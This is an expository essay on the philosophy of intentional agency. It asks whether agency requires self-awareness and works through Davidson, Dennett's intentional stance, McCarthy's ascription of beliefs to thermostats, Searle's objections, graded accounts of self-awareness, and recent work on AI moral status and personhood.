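# Does Intentional Agency Require Self-Awareness? Self-Knowledge, Reach and Problem-Solving Ability

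## What intentional agency means

People say that a company wants a market, or that a chess program wants its opponent's queen. Listeners understand these remarks and can often use them to predict what the company or program will do, even though neither has to be aware of its own existence. Philosophers of mind and action disagree about what makes such remarks correct, if anything does. Candidates include self-awareness, problem-solving ability, and how much of the world a system controls.

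A system has intentional agency when its beliefs and desires explain what it does. O'Brien, in *Intentional agency*, points out that people have many untutored ideas about freedom, consciousness and knowledge, but probably few about intentional agency as such. The intentional agents people think about are usually also persons or moral agents, and people focus on the features that make them persons.

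### Intentionality, intention and agency

The word "intentional" is itself a source of confusion. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) warns readers that he uses it in two ways, one derived from "intentionality" and the other from "intention".

Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the closest synonym. Modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that all mental states, and nothing else, have intentionality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry explains, Brentano was puzzled that the object of a mental state need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not. A belief can also be about another belief,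 which philosophers call higher-order intentionality.

An intention is a commitment to act. It is only one of the many mental states that have intentionality, which means that they are about something. A belief that it will rain, for example, is about the weather but doesn't commit the believer to doing anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes the connection between intentionality and intending as peripheral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry distinguishes three forms of intention. A writer may intend to finish an article by the end of the month, may be typing with the intention of producing an opening sentence, and may be typing these particular words intentionally. Bratman (1987), whose planning theory concentrates on intentions for the future, treats them as elements of partial plans. They are useful because they are commitments.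 In Bridewell's example, someone who intends to buy bread can already plan on a sandwich for the next day's lunch, while someone who merely likes the idea of bread can't count on having any.

The word "intentional" has two senses in "intentional agency". Beliefs and desires have intentionality, meaning that they are about something, and the behaviour they explain is, in the central cases, done on purpose.

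Intentional agency is also much narrower than agency in general. In the widest sense, any cause can be said to act on whatever it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry moves from a fire that burns a log, to ants that build a nest and a cat that stalks a bird, to people who knit sweaters and make phone calls. The ants and the cat act in a sense that the fire does not, and a long tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle treats the knitting as different from both.

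### The belief-desire account of action

The standard account of intentional action goes back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. He called this attitude and belief together a primary reason. The attitude need not be a considered judgement. His examples include moral views, economic prejudices and passing urges. For example, a man may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing that it would be worth doing.

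In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one by going there. This desire and belief justify the trip in the weak sense that, from Larry's point of view, they count in favor of going. Suppose Larry also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. This second pair would justify the trip just as well. If Larry nevertheless went for the haircut and not for the soda, something must distinguish the reason he acted on from the reason he merely had. Davidson's answer is that the first desire and belief caused him to go, and the second pair did not.

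Some philosophers reject this answer. They hold that explanations of action cite a goal rather than a prior cause, and they distinguish the two reasons by asking what Larry would have done in other circumstances. He would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, and he would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair. The dispute has some bearing on companies and programs, because this test needs only facts about how behaviour would vary, whereas Davidson's version requires states inside the agent, or belonging to it, that cause the action.

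Both sides can accept Davidson's further point that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. His wish for light explains the action described as turning on the light, but not as alerting the prowler. The same applies to larger agents. If a company cuts its prices to sell more and thereby ruins a competitor in another country, the ruin is an effect of the price cut, but showing that it was an aim takes further evidence, and the size of the effect is not evidence by itself.

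Later work has amended the account in two places, the first of which concerns intention. A person may want clean teeth and believe that this requires a dentist, yet not move until she intends to go. Bratman used such cases to argue that intentions settle what to do in a way that desires do not, and Davidson himself came to accept that intending cannot be reduced to believing and desiring. In the version that most philosophers now call standard, the desire and the belief produce an intention, which produces the movement.

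The other amendment concerns how the desire and belief cause the movement. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a second man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief have caused the very movement they would justify, but he has not let go intentionally. Some replies add a condition of sensitivity or guidance, which requires the movement in a real action to stay responsive to what the situation demands. The climber's movement fails this condition because his hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed that a safety latch fastened it to his hips. If these replies are right, control in response to circumstances is already part of the account of action before anyone applies it to companies or machines.

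The account's stated conditions do not include self-awareness. Larry needs beliefs about barbers, but he does not obviously need beliefs about his own beliefs. However, Larry believes that *he* can get a haircut by going, and an opponent may reply that nobody could believe this without some representation of himself.

The account also leaves open what it takes to have a belief or desire, and whether unusual systems count as agents depends heavily on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry contrasts two positions. Most defenders of the standard account are realists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has internal states with the right content. Daniel Dennett holds that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is appropriate when doing so yields successful predictions, and he calls this method of prediction the intentional stance. Davidson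 was stricter than most realists and held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires.

Accounts of intentional agency can reach very different verdicts on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People say that it wants to win and that it places stones where it believes they will be most effective, although, as Bridewell observes, nothing in its structure corresponds to a belief or a desire. When the professional Lee Se-dol played against it, he could not predict its moves from the way it was built. He could only ask what a rational opponent trying to win would do. Dennett takes this as a reason to count the program as having goals, whereas a realist will want to know what internal states it has.

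### Four properties that tend to travel together

An adult human being who wants something usually has four further properties, and discussions of agency often pass from one to another without notice.

*Self-awareness* covers several capacities, from representing one's own body to having beliefs about one's own beliefs. Even if intentional agency requires the simplest of these, it may not require the most demanding.

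*Phenomenal consciousness* means that there is something it is like to be the system. A toothache feels a certain way whether or not the sufferer reflects on being in pain, so consciousness in this sense does not require beliefs about oneself.

*Problem-solving ability* is a matter of how hard and how varied the problems are for which a system can find solutions.

A system's *span of control* is the range of things in the world, across space, time and kind, that it can steer in response to what it detects. (In management, the phrase means the number of subordinates a manager has.) A volcano can cool a continent's climate, but it has no span of control because it does not adjust its eruption to the temperature.

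There is some evidence that people ordinarily treat a form of awareness as part of acting intentionally. In experiments that Bridewell summarises, the psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people expect an intentional action to involve both skill and awareness, meaning that the agent knows it is carrying out its intention. Bridewell gives the example of Amelia, who means to give away an old coat but cannot find it. She takes a box of other things to the donation centre and learns afterwards that her mother had packed the coat in the box. She intended to donate the coat and did so, but she did not know it at the time. Bridewell suggests that for practical purposes one might require only that an agent can report which intentions it is carrying out. This modest form of awareness falls well short of a general conception of oneself, and requiring it leaves open whether the agent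 is conscious.

### Five cases and three claims

People have all four properties, so the useful cases are those with some of the properties but not others. The table gives first impressions of five such cases, and several of these impressions are open to challenge.

| Case | Self-awareness | Phenomenal consciousness | Problem-solving ability | Span of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat, which switches a heater to keep a room at a set temperature | None | None | Almost none | One quantity in one room |
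| A spider, which walks about and catches prey | At most a representation of its own body | Disputed | Modest, over a few kinds of problem | Its body and its near surroundings |
| A chess program, which chooses moves in a game | No beliefs about itself | No evidence of any | Very high, in one game | One side's pieces on a board |
| A large company, which makes and sells goods in many countries | Disputed: it keeps accounts of itself and plans its own future | Apparently none beyond that of its members | High and varied, through staff and machines | Prices, factories and people, over decades |
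| A theorem prover, which searches for a formal proof of a given statement | No beliefs about itself | No evidence of any | High, within mathematics | Almost none |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, and that these movements have a purpose for the spider. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quote his conclusion that the contrast between acting and merely being moved is the same in spiders as in people. If so, the contrast cannot depend on anything that people have and spiders lack. But Frankfurt's conclusion concerns purposive movement, and a common ranking of kinds of action places the spider's walk below intentional action, with the self-conscious acts of human agents higher still. Frankfurt thought that persons differ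 from other agents because they reflect on their own motives, in the form of desires about their desires, which implies that an agent can lack such reflection.

The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues define a minimal kind of agency that does not require mental states. An organism has it if it is distinct from its environment, regulates its own interactions with that environment, and maintains itself through its metabolism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bacteria meet this definition and existing artificial systems do not, which rules out the chess program. The definition captures something real about living things, but it does not help us decide whether the program wants the queen, because that question concerns beliefs and goals rather than metabolism.

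One claim about such cases is that intentional agency requires self-awareness. If self-awareness means having beliefs about one's own beliefs, the spider and the chess program lack it, and the company has it only if its accounts and plans amount to beliefs of its own. If representing one's own body is enough, the spider may be self-aware.

Another claim is that apparent intentionality, the degree to which observers find it natural or useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals, varies with the system's span of control and not with the amount or intricacy of the computation behind its behaviour. The company and the theorem prover seem to support this, since people readily talk about what a company wants but rarely about what a theorem prover wants. The chess program is harder to explain, because people readily say that it wants the queen even though it controls nothing beyond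 the chessboard.

The remaining claim is that a pure problem solver, which returns solutions to stated problems and does nothing to bring about any state of the world, can lack goals altogether. The theorem prover comes closest to this among the five. Each problem it receives contains a condition that a correct proof must meet, and a good prover usually meets it. It is a separate question whether the prover therefore *wants* the condition to hold, or wants anything at all. Those who think it need not must explain how it can be so competent without a goal.

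## The intentional stance

Deciding whether a theorem prover wants anything requires a test for wanting. The best-known candidate is Dennett's test of successful prediction from the intentional stance. He developed it in two papers ten years apart, and the second makes a bolder claim.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance, predicting the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the player could trace the flow of energy through the circuits until the computer produces its move, but in practice there are far too many variables. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when someone sees that the computer won't respond because it has no power.

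Someone taking the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and relies on what its parts are for. With a copy of the program, they can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move, provided nothing malfunctions. Most people take this stance towards an alarm clock, since they can tell from the dial when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. The player's best hope is to take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move and expecting the machine to make it. This is quicker than the other two stances but riskier, because the prediction fails if the machine breaks down, as a design-stance prediction would, and also whenever the program is working normally but plays badly.

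### The strategy applied to one position

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981), a later paper, gives the steps in their fullest form. It also mentions a chess computer that will not take a knight because doing so would lose a rook. Such a position is easy to construct. Suppose a person is playing White against a program. One of the program's pawns (b7) stands on a long diagonal between a white bishop (g2) and an undefended black rook in the corner (a8). White moves a knight to a square (a6) where only that pawn can capture it. If the pawn takes the knight, it leaves the diagonal and the bishop can take the rook.

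The player begins by assuming that the program is rational. Dennett recommends starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as mistakes come to light.

Next the player works out what the program ought to believe. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The program has received every move of the game, so the player credits it with true beliefs about where the pieces stand. The player also assumes the program is rational, and so credits it with the belief that capturing the knight will lose the rook. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an error in entering a move.

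We then attribute desires, again choosing those the system ought to have. For human beings, Dennett lists survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The list for a chess program is much shorter and follows from its purpose. We attribute to it the desire to win and, as a means to winning, the desire to keep its more valuable pieces, such as a rook rather than a knight.

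The player therefore predicts that the program will leave the knight alone, but may not be able to say what it will do instead. It could move the rook off the diagonal, which would put the knight in real danger, but other moves may be just as good. Dennett concedes this but points out that the strategy is still informative, because in a typical position it narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

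The beliefs and desires attributed to the program depend on each other. If it were playing a chess variant where the aim is to lose one's pieces, the same beliefs would lead the player to expect the capture. So one can't infer what the program wants from a single move without independent grounds for saying what it believes, and vice versa. Dennett accepts this circularity, but he thinks that for living things the attributions are constrained by the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. For a chess program, the designers' purpose takes the place of need.

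### What the test leaves out

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He denied that this commits anyone to saying that the computer *really* has beliefs and desires. A sceptic may prefer to speak of "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", but will reason about the knight in the same way and reach the same prediction.

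Dennett added that people treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what the machines are made of, where they came from, or whether they are conscious or self-conscious. Self-awareness is therefore not part of the test. He does make self-consciousness a condition of being a person, which is a more demanding status.

The player can predict the program's move without attributing self-awareness to it. Although the player credits the program with wanting to save *its* rook, a belief that Black's rook is in danger and a desire that Black should win yield the same prediction, and neither requires the program to represent itself as Black. In this respect the chess program is an easier case than Larry at the barber's.

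By 1981 Dennett had become less cautious. He held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in many circumstances is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He expected resistance, and reported that his earlier arguments had persuaded few people.

### Thermostats with beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy came to a similar view while thinking about how to design intelligent programs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguished whether it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine from whether it is useful, two questions that Dennett had tended to treat as one. The ascription is legitimate, though not necessarily of much use, when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or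 repair or improve it.

McCarthy's example is a thermostat. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. It also doesn't need to understand the concept of "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

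McCarthy wanted a general way to judge such ascriptions. He wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. For the thermostat, *B* pairs each of three states with one sentence. He thought no single formula for *B* could cover every machine, so he listed criteria for choosing a good one. The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, be as consistent as possible, and change in reasonable ways as information comes in. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. A smaller set of beliefs is better than a larger one if it still accounts for all the machine's changes of state and outputs. The thermostat meets these criteria fairly well, although it does no reasoning.

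Engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without talk of belief. McCarthy admitted that he used the example partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy, but he gave a better reason in a magazine draft, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983). If people only ever thought about sets with one member, they wouldn't bother with the concept of number, but a theory of numbers that left out zero and one would be worse. Similarly, a general theory of belief should cover the thermostat as a limiting case, like the number one, while a stone is like zero.

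Dennett also regards the thermostat as a limiting case, but he is less willing to say what its beliefs are about. The same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to a different sensor and switch. Its internal states determine only that something is too high or too low, and its belief is about this room's temperature only because the thermostat happens to be installed here.

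He then imagines improving the device. It gets an eye to recognise shivering occupants and an ear to hear people say how cold they are. It learns enough geography to infer that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other things that the device could control without being rebuilt, until heating is the only plausible subject for its beliefs. Dennett is then prepared to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

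Dennett's improvements extend the thermostat's span of control and also make its internal processing more complex, so we can't tell from the example which of the two explains apparent intentionality. McCarthy offers a little evidence that complexity is not enough. He observes that a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is harder to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car.

McCarthy also thought that Dennett credited chess programs with too much. The programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and no program could represent the thought that White might exploit Black's weak pawn by putting pressure on it. He believed that this explained many of their weaknesses. If he was right, an opponent could predict such a program better by ascribing fewer beliefs to it, which Dennett's own method allows.

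### The lectern and the lightning

Dennett raises the obvious worry that everything passes the test, using the lectern in front of him as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett replies that the stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and he chose the belief and desire to fit. With the chess program, the player did not know what would happen to the knight until he or she used the stance to predict it. McCarthy's preference for economy also gives no reason to ascribe beliefs to the lectern, since everything it does can be explained without them.

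Lightning is a harder case. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths, so one can protect a water pump by offering it a more obvious path. The advice was useful and told Dennett something he did not already know. He allows that the strategy works here "at least a little bit". On his account, lightning can differ from a mouse only in how much the strategy predicts. It yields one sort of prediction about lightning. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, the strategy predicts that it will go to the cheese, and the same few beliefs and desires yield further predictions if someone moves the cat, removes the cheese or blocks the hole. Dennett requires the strategy to predict "reliably" and "voluminously" but gives no figure for either, so the test is better at ranking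 systems than at sorting them into agents and non-agents.

### Dependence on what the observer knows

Critics also complain that the stance makes agency a product of ignorance. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to mention its beliefs. If a clever enough engineer could understand a chess program or a human being equally well, it seems that these would be believers for most of us but not for the engineer. Dennett invited this complaint in 1971 when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

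In 1981 Dennett clarified that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed if they did is an objective matter. He used an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But many other movements, by many other people, would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market. Martians who don't notice this have missed a real pattern, even though their predictions are perfect.

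Dennett developed the idea in "Real Patterns" (1991), where he counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is more compact than a point-by-point record. A player's short list of what a chess program believes and wants is such a description. It replaces an enormous record of electrical events and would serve equally well for a different machine with the same skill. The description can be imperfect, since no one is perfectly rational. If two rival descriptions of a person fit about equally well, Dennett says, there may be no fact about which set of beliefs the person has. He presents this as a mild realism, on which beliefs are as real as the patterns we describe when we attribute them.

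Compression would also explain why thermostats are borderline cases. A description of the mechanism is already short, so talking about beliefs shortens it very little. McCarthy noticed that it still saves something, because the same three beliefs and goal apply to all thermostats, however they measure and represent temperature.

McCarthy was more relaxed about the role of ignorance. He thought people ascribe beliefs precisely because there are limits to what they can find out and compute, and he argued that these limits remain even when they have a complete listing of a program. The program's current state is usually hidden, a simulation may be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations will establish a general statement about what it does. He imagined robots living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Even if the robots knew the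 rule and the starting arrangement exactly, they could not in general predict their world faster than it unfolds, because a robot that could do so would be able to predict its own next act and then do something else. McCarthy concluded, without claiming to prove it, that a successful robot would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to the others.

McCarthy's examples from daily life suggest that the right description depends on what the speaker is trying to do. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) considers a bank customer who says that a cash machine won't pay out because it knows the account is empty. The customer wants to get money another time and does well to treat the machine as if it knows such things. This way of speaking can be useful to experts too. When the upstairs rooms of McCarthy's own house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the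 rooms were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The plumber found that the cause was instead a stuck valve, so one of the controllers had "tried" to shut off the water and couldn't. The mental vocabulary helped to list the possible faults, and a physical inspection found the actual one. Dennett's chess player can likewise play against the machine, redesign it and repair it, changing stance each time without contradiction.

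In one laboratory case, the observers knew the physics. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field, and the spheres formed snake-like chains. When a chain picked up a plastic bead as a head, it swam about collecting loose spheres and moved faster as it grew. One of the physicists joked that it had a bad temper. In *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2018), beim Graben argues that a cleverer observer can still use the intentional stance, since known laws of mechanics, electrodynamics and fluid flow fully account for the snakes. The case does show that people who know the physics can still be tempted to take the stance. It is weaker evidence that the stance is correct, because Dennett's test is successful prediction and a joke about bad temper predicts very little.

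### As-if and original intentionality

The American philosopher John Searle thought that both men mistook a way of talking for a fact. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three, and Searle called the answer his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for computers.

Searle's objection distinguishes original intentionality from derived intentionality and from the mere appearance of intentionality. A thirsty person has original intentionality, because the desire for water is about water regardless of how anyone describes it. Words on a page have only derived intentionality, because they mean what people use them to mean. A dry lawn described as thirsty has no intentionality and only behaves *as if* it wanted water. Searle held that thermostats and chess programs are like the lawn, however well such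 descriptions of them work, and he tied original intentionality to consciousness.

Dennett denies that there is a further fact about which systems really have beliefs, so he does not claim to have found original intentionality in the thermostat. He says that any attempt to separate real believers from systems that people find it useful to treat as believers would either never end or be settled by stipulation. His improved thermostat is meant to make this plausible. Each improvement only adds connections to the device's surroundings and functions for its internal states, yet by the end, talk of its beliefs is hard to dismiss.

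A defender of Searle can answer that a long series of small improvements need not produce a mind, and that a line can exist even if it is hard to say where it falls. Searle's best-known argument is meant to support this answer. He imagines a person who knows no Chinese but produces sensible Chinese replies by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle says that nobody here understands Chinese, even though the replies are right. McCarthy replies that the person is only the hardware, and that the process the person carries out may understand Chinese, much as a program can follow instructions in a language that the computer running it does not use.

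Neither side can point to an observation that would change the other's mind, since they agree about how all these systems behave. The disagreement is less of a problem for the stance as an account of apparent intentionality, because even on Searle's view, Dennett has explained much of when and why people talk about systems in intentional terms.

### Whether the fit will last

People who study the risks of AI have a more practical objection. They worry that an advanced system might do something new and disastrous once deployed, and they often explain this worry by saying that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. The system's behavior so far may fit the hypothesis that it is pursuing some goal, but none of that behavior was disastrous. If being an agent consists only in behaving as the intentional stance predicts, this fit doesn't by itself give any reason to expect the same goal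 to guide the system in a setting unlike any observed before.

Every move a chess program makes in a thousand games may fit the desire to win. The moves may also fit a set of habits that happen to beat ordinary opponents but would fail in an unusual position. An observer who has seen only ordinary games cannot tell that desire from those habits.

One reply is that Dennett asks for reliable prediction, and a description that breaks down as soon as circumstances change was never reliable. This is a fair point about the definition, since a system counts as an intentional system only if the stance would also succeed in circumstances nobody has yet seen. But the observer still needs grounds for thinking that it would, and past success is only part of them. In 1971 Dennett said that one should expect the stance to work when there is reason to think the system is well designed, and for animals he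 found that reason in natural selection. That reason is limited to the conditions in which selection took place. For a machine, the grounds would have to come from how people built or trained it, or from examining the mechanism that produces its behaviour. Defenders of the stance can accept this and still call any system whose behaviour it predicts an "agent", so long as they don't treat the word as an explanation of why the predictions will continue to come true.

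## Kinds of self-awareness

The intentional stance works on thermostats and chess programs, which have no beliefs about themselves, so someone who thinks agents must be self-aware will say the test is too easy. There are at least four kinds of self-awareness, and the strength of this objection depends on which kind they mean.

Suppose a robot carries medicines around a hospital and returns to its charger when its battery runs low. It *monitors its own state*, so it can respond to a fact about itself as well as to facts about the corridors. Without this capacity, it would keep going until its battery ran out. A sensor and a simple rule are enough for monitoring, and the robot needs no other information about itself.

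The robot may also *represent its own body as an object in the world*, by storing its width and position on the same map as the beds and doors. It can then work out in advance that it won't fit between two trolleys, whereas a robot whose map leaves out its body could find this out only by trying the gap.

Now suppose the hospital broadcasts a message that Unit 7 must go to the pharmacy. The robot may understand the message and have Unit 7's position on its map, but it will set off only if it believes that it is Unit 7. People express this kind of knowledge with the word "I". A system that can *think of itself as "I"* can recognize that information about a particular object is about itself, and act on it.

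Finally, a system may have *beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires*. A robot with this capacity could suspect that its belief about the lift is out of date and go to check, or could want to be less keen on shortcuts. Any robot that takes in new information can replace a false belief, but only one with beliefs about its beliefs can ask which of them are likely to be false.

None of these capacities obviously requires phenomenal consciousness, and a system can have some without the others. Philosophers and computer scientists have ordered them differently and used "self-conscious" for different ones.

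### McCarthy's small systems

McCarthy wrote *Small Intentional Systems* in 1979, the same year as his paper on thermostats. It is a short note on the simplest candidates for having beliefs or goals. He wanted cases that people could fully understand as programs, so they could see how the mental description relates to the underlying process.

McCarthy began with a book, which might be described as believing the sentences in it. If the book is long, there is probably only one way to read it as a collection of sentences. But a book never changes, and McCarthy reserved judgement on whether a theory of belief should cover it. He then imagined a program that derives new sentences from old ones, with no inputs or outputs and no goal to direct its search. Observers can at least ask whether its beliefs are true and its reasoning correct. A thermostat does have a goal, but McCarthy saw no point in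 ascribing to it any beliefs about itself.

Self-consciousness, in McCarthy's sense, appears in systems that deal with physical objects. Such a system would have a very strange view of the world if it didn't count its own body as one of them. It also needs to know how its actions affect that body and that the body is present in every situation it meets. These last two requirements bring the system close to thinking of itself as "I", because they single out one object as the one that moves when the system acts. McCarthy did not require the system to recognise other minds or to have beliefs about its own beliefs and goals, which he reserved for a higher level.

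By McCarthy's standard, the hospital robot would therefore count as self-conscious once it had a suitable model of its own body. Many philosophers would say self-consciousness requires much more. Two people may disagree about whether agents must be self-conscious only because one is thinking of McCarthy's robot and the other of a person examining her motives.

### Maps with a "you are here"

In *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999) offer a more detailed series of levels. Unlike Dennett, they take intentionality to be an intrinsic property of a system. They also think it comes in degrees, which depend on the kinds of representation the system has.

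A *cued* representation stands for something in the current situation. When a chicken sees a certain shape in the sky and takes it for a hawk, the shape prompts the representation. A cat waiting outside a mouse hole can't see the mouse, but its representation is still cued, since the mouse is part of the situation and prompted it. A *detached* representation can be active whether or not the thing is there. Brinck and Gärdenfors cite the psychologist Edward Tolman's work on rats, which began in the 1930s. The rats found good routes through mazes to distant food, and the best explanation is that they had something like a map. A chimpanzee that breaks off a twig and strips it to catch termites even represents a tool that does not yet exist.

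Brinck and Gärdenfors call the collection of an animal's detached representations its *inner world*. An animal with an inner world can try out several actions in its head and carry out the best one, while an animal with only cued representations must rely on trial and error. An inner world is therefore a large advantage when errors are dangerous.

To act, an agent with an inner world must also know its own place in it, just as someone using a map must know where they are on it. In Brinck and Gärdenfors's example, Liz Taylor is due at the dentist at noon on 1 April. To keep the appointment, the patient must know not only this fact but also that she is Liz Taylor and that today is 1 April. They call this *indexical self-awareness*, after words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when.

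The rat in the maze also has indexical self-awareness, since it must represent its present location to plan a route. According to Brinck and Gärdenfors, this does not require the rat to be able to imagine being somewhere else, wish that it were at the junction near the food bowl, or foresee that it will be hungry in two hours and had better start now. They agree with those who think that agents must be self-aware, but they require only indexical self-awareness, which rats have.

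The highest level adds *detached self-awareness*, the ability to represent oneself apart from one's current situation. Someone who expects to lose her job uses this ability when she considers what she would do afterward. Small children seem to lack part of it. In a classic experiment by Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, a child sits at a table facing the two smaller of three model mountains, while a doll faces the large one. When asked to draw what the doll sees, younger children draw the view from their own seat. Piaget thought children could take the doll's view from about the age of seven, though later research puts the age much lower.

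For Brinck and Gärdenfors, full self-consciousness requires connecting the two kinds of self-awareness. A person who sees a tall, sad creature in a mirror and realises "I am that creature" has made the connection. Brinck and Gärdenfors also claim that only humans plan for needs they do not yet have, for example by building a shelter in summer because winter will be cold. They attribute the squirrel's food storing to instinct because, in their view, the squirrel has no representation of the goal. The claim about planning is less secure than the distinctions because it rests on the animal evidence available in 1999.

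### Dennett puts self-consciousness last

Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), considers six conditions that philosophers have proposed for being a person. The first three are being rational, having beliefs and desires ascribed to one, and being the object of a certain stance. Dennett thinks these depend on one another and together amount to being an intentional system. The other three are the ability to take the same stance towards others, the ability to communicate in language, and finally a special kind of consciousness, which he interprets as self-consciousness. Each of these depends on the ones before it.

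To take the intentional stance towards others, a system needs beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Dennett calls such a system a second-order intentional system. The beliefs don't have to be about the system itself. He discusses a dog whose owner, Peter Ashley, was sitting in the only chair she was allowed to sleep in. She whimpered without success, then went to the front door and scratched at it. When Ashley got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe, falsely, that she wanted to go out.

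Dennett then casts doubt on his own example. The dog may have learnt only that Ashley goes to the door when she scratches, which requires no beliefs about his mind. A new trick, such as running to the window and growling suspiciously, would be better evidence of such beliefs. Yet Dennett is willing to count a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a predator from its nest as a second-order system, even though the behaviour is instinctive. We can't explain why birds do this without mentioning the predator's false belief, but on his view nothing inside the bird has to represent that belief. A realist about beliefs would reject this conclusion because it credits the bird with a sophisticated intention that no part of the bird contains.

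Language requires more. Dennett adopts the philosopher Paul Grice's account, in which a speaker who means something intends the hearer to respond, and to do so because the hearer recognises that intention. Few speakers notice having these intentions, so Dennett concludes that they are usually unconscious.

People need self-consciousness to exchange reasons, because someone can give the reasons for her action, and be argued out of it, only if she is aware of what she is doing. Dennett connects this with Frankfurt's idea that persons have *second-order volitions*, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Someone can want to know what a craving for heroin feels like without wanting the craving to move her to act. Her desire is then second-order but not a volition. To act on a second-order volition, Dennett says, a person must treat herself as she would treat someone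 else, by offering herself arguments, threats or bribes.

On this account, self-consciousness depends on agency, but not the other way around. Dennett is using "self-consciousness" to mean the capacity to examine and change one's motives, so his argument does not rule out the claim by Brinck and Gärdenfors that even a simple agent must represent where it is. He also rejects the idea that anyone who believes something must believe that they believe it, since the second belief is always a further fact.

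### Agency and moral status

These distinctions have consequences for ethics. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues ask which AI systems might have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. They distinguish three levels of agency. An *intentional* agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A *reflective* agent can also form attitudes towards its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and so endorse or reject them. A *rational* agent can also assess whether they are justified.

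The division matters because Long, Sebo and colleagues treat agency, alongside consciousness, as a possible basis for moral status. If intentional agency were enough, many more systems could qualify for moral status than if it required reflection or rational assessment. They don't claim to know which level of agency is needed, or that agency is enough without consciousness. If it is, a system's ability to form beliefs about its own beliefs could affect what people owe it.

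Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, reduces Dennett's conditions for personhood to three: agency, the ability to understand other minds, and self-awareness. For Ward, a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals, or that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. He regards these two definitions as essentially equivalent. Neither includes self-awareness, which he requires of persons but not of all agents.

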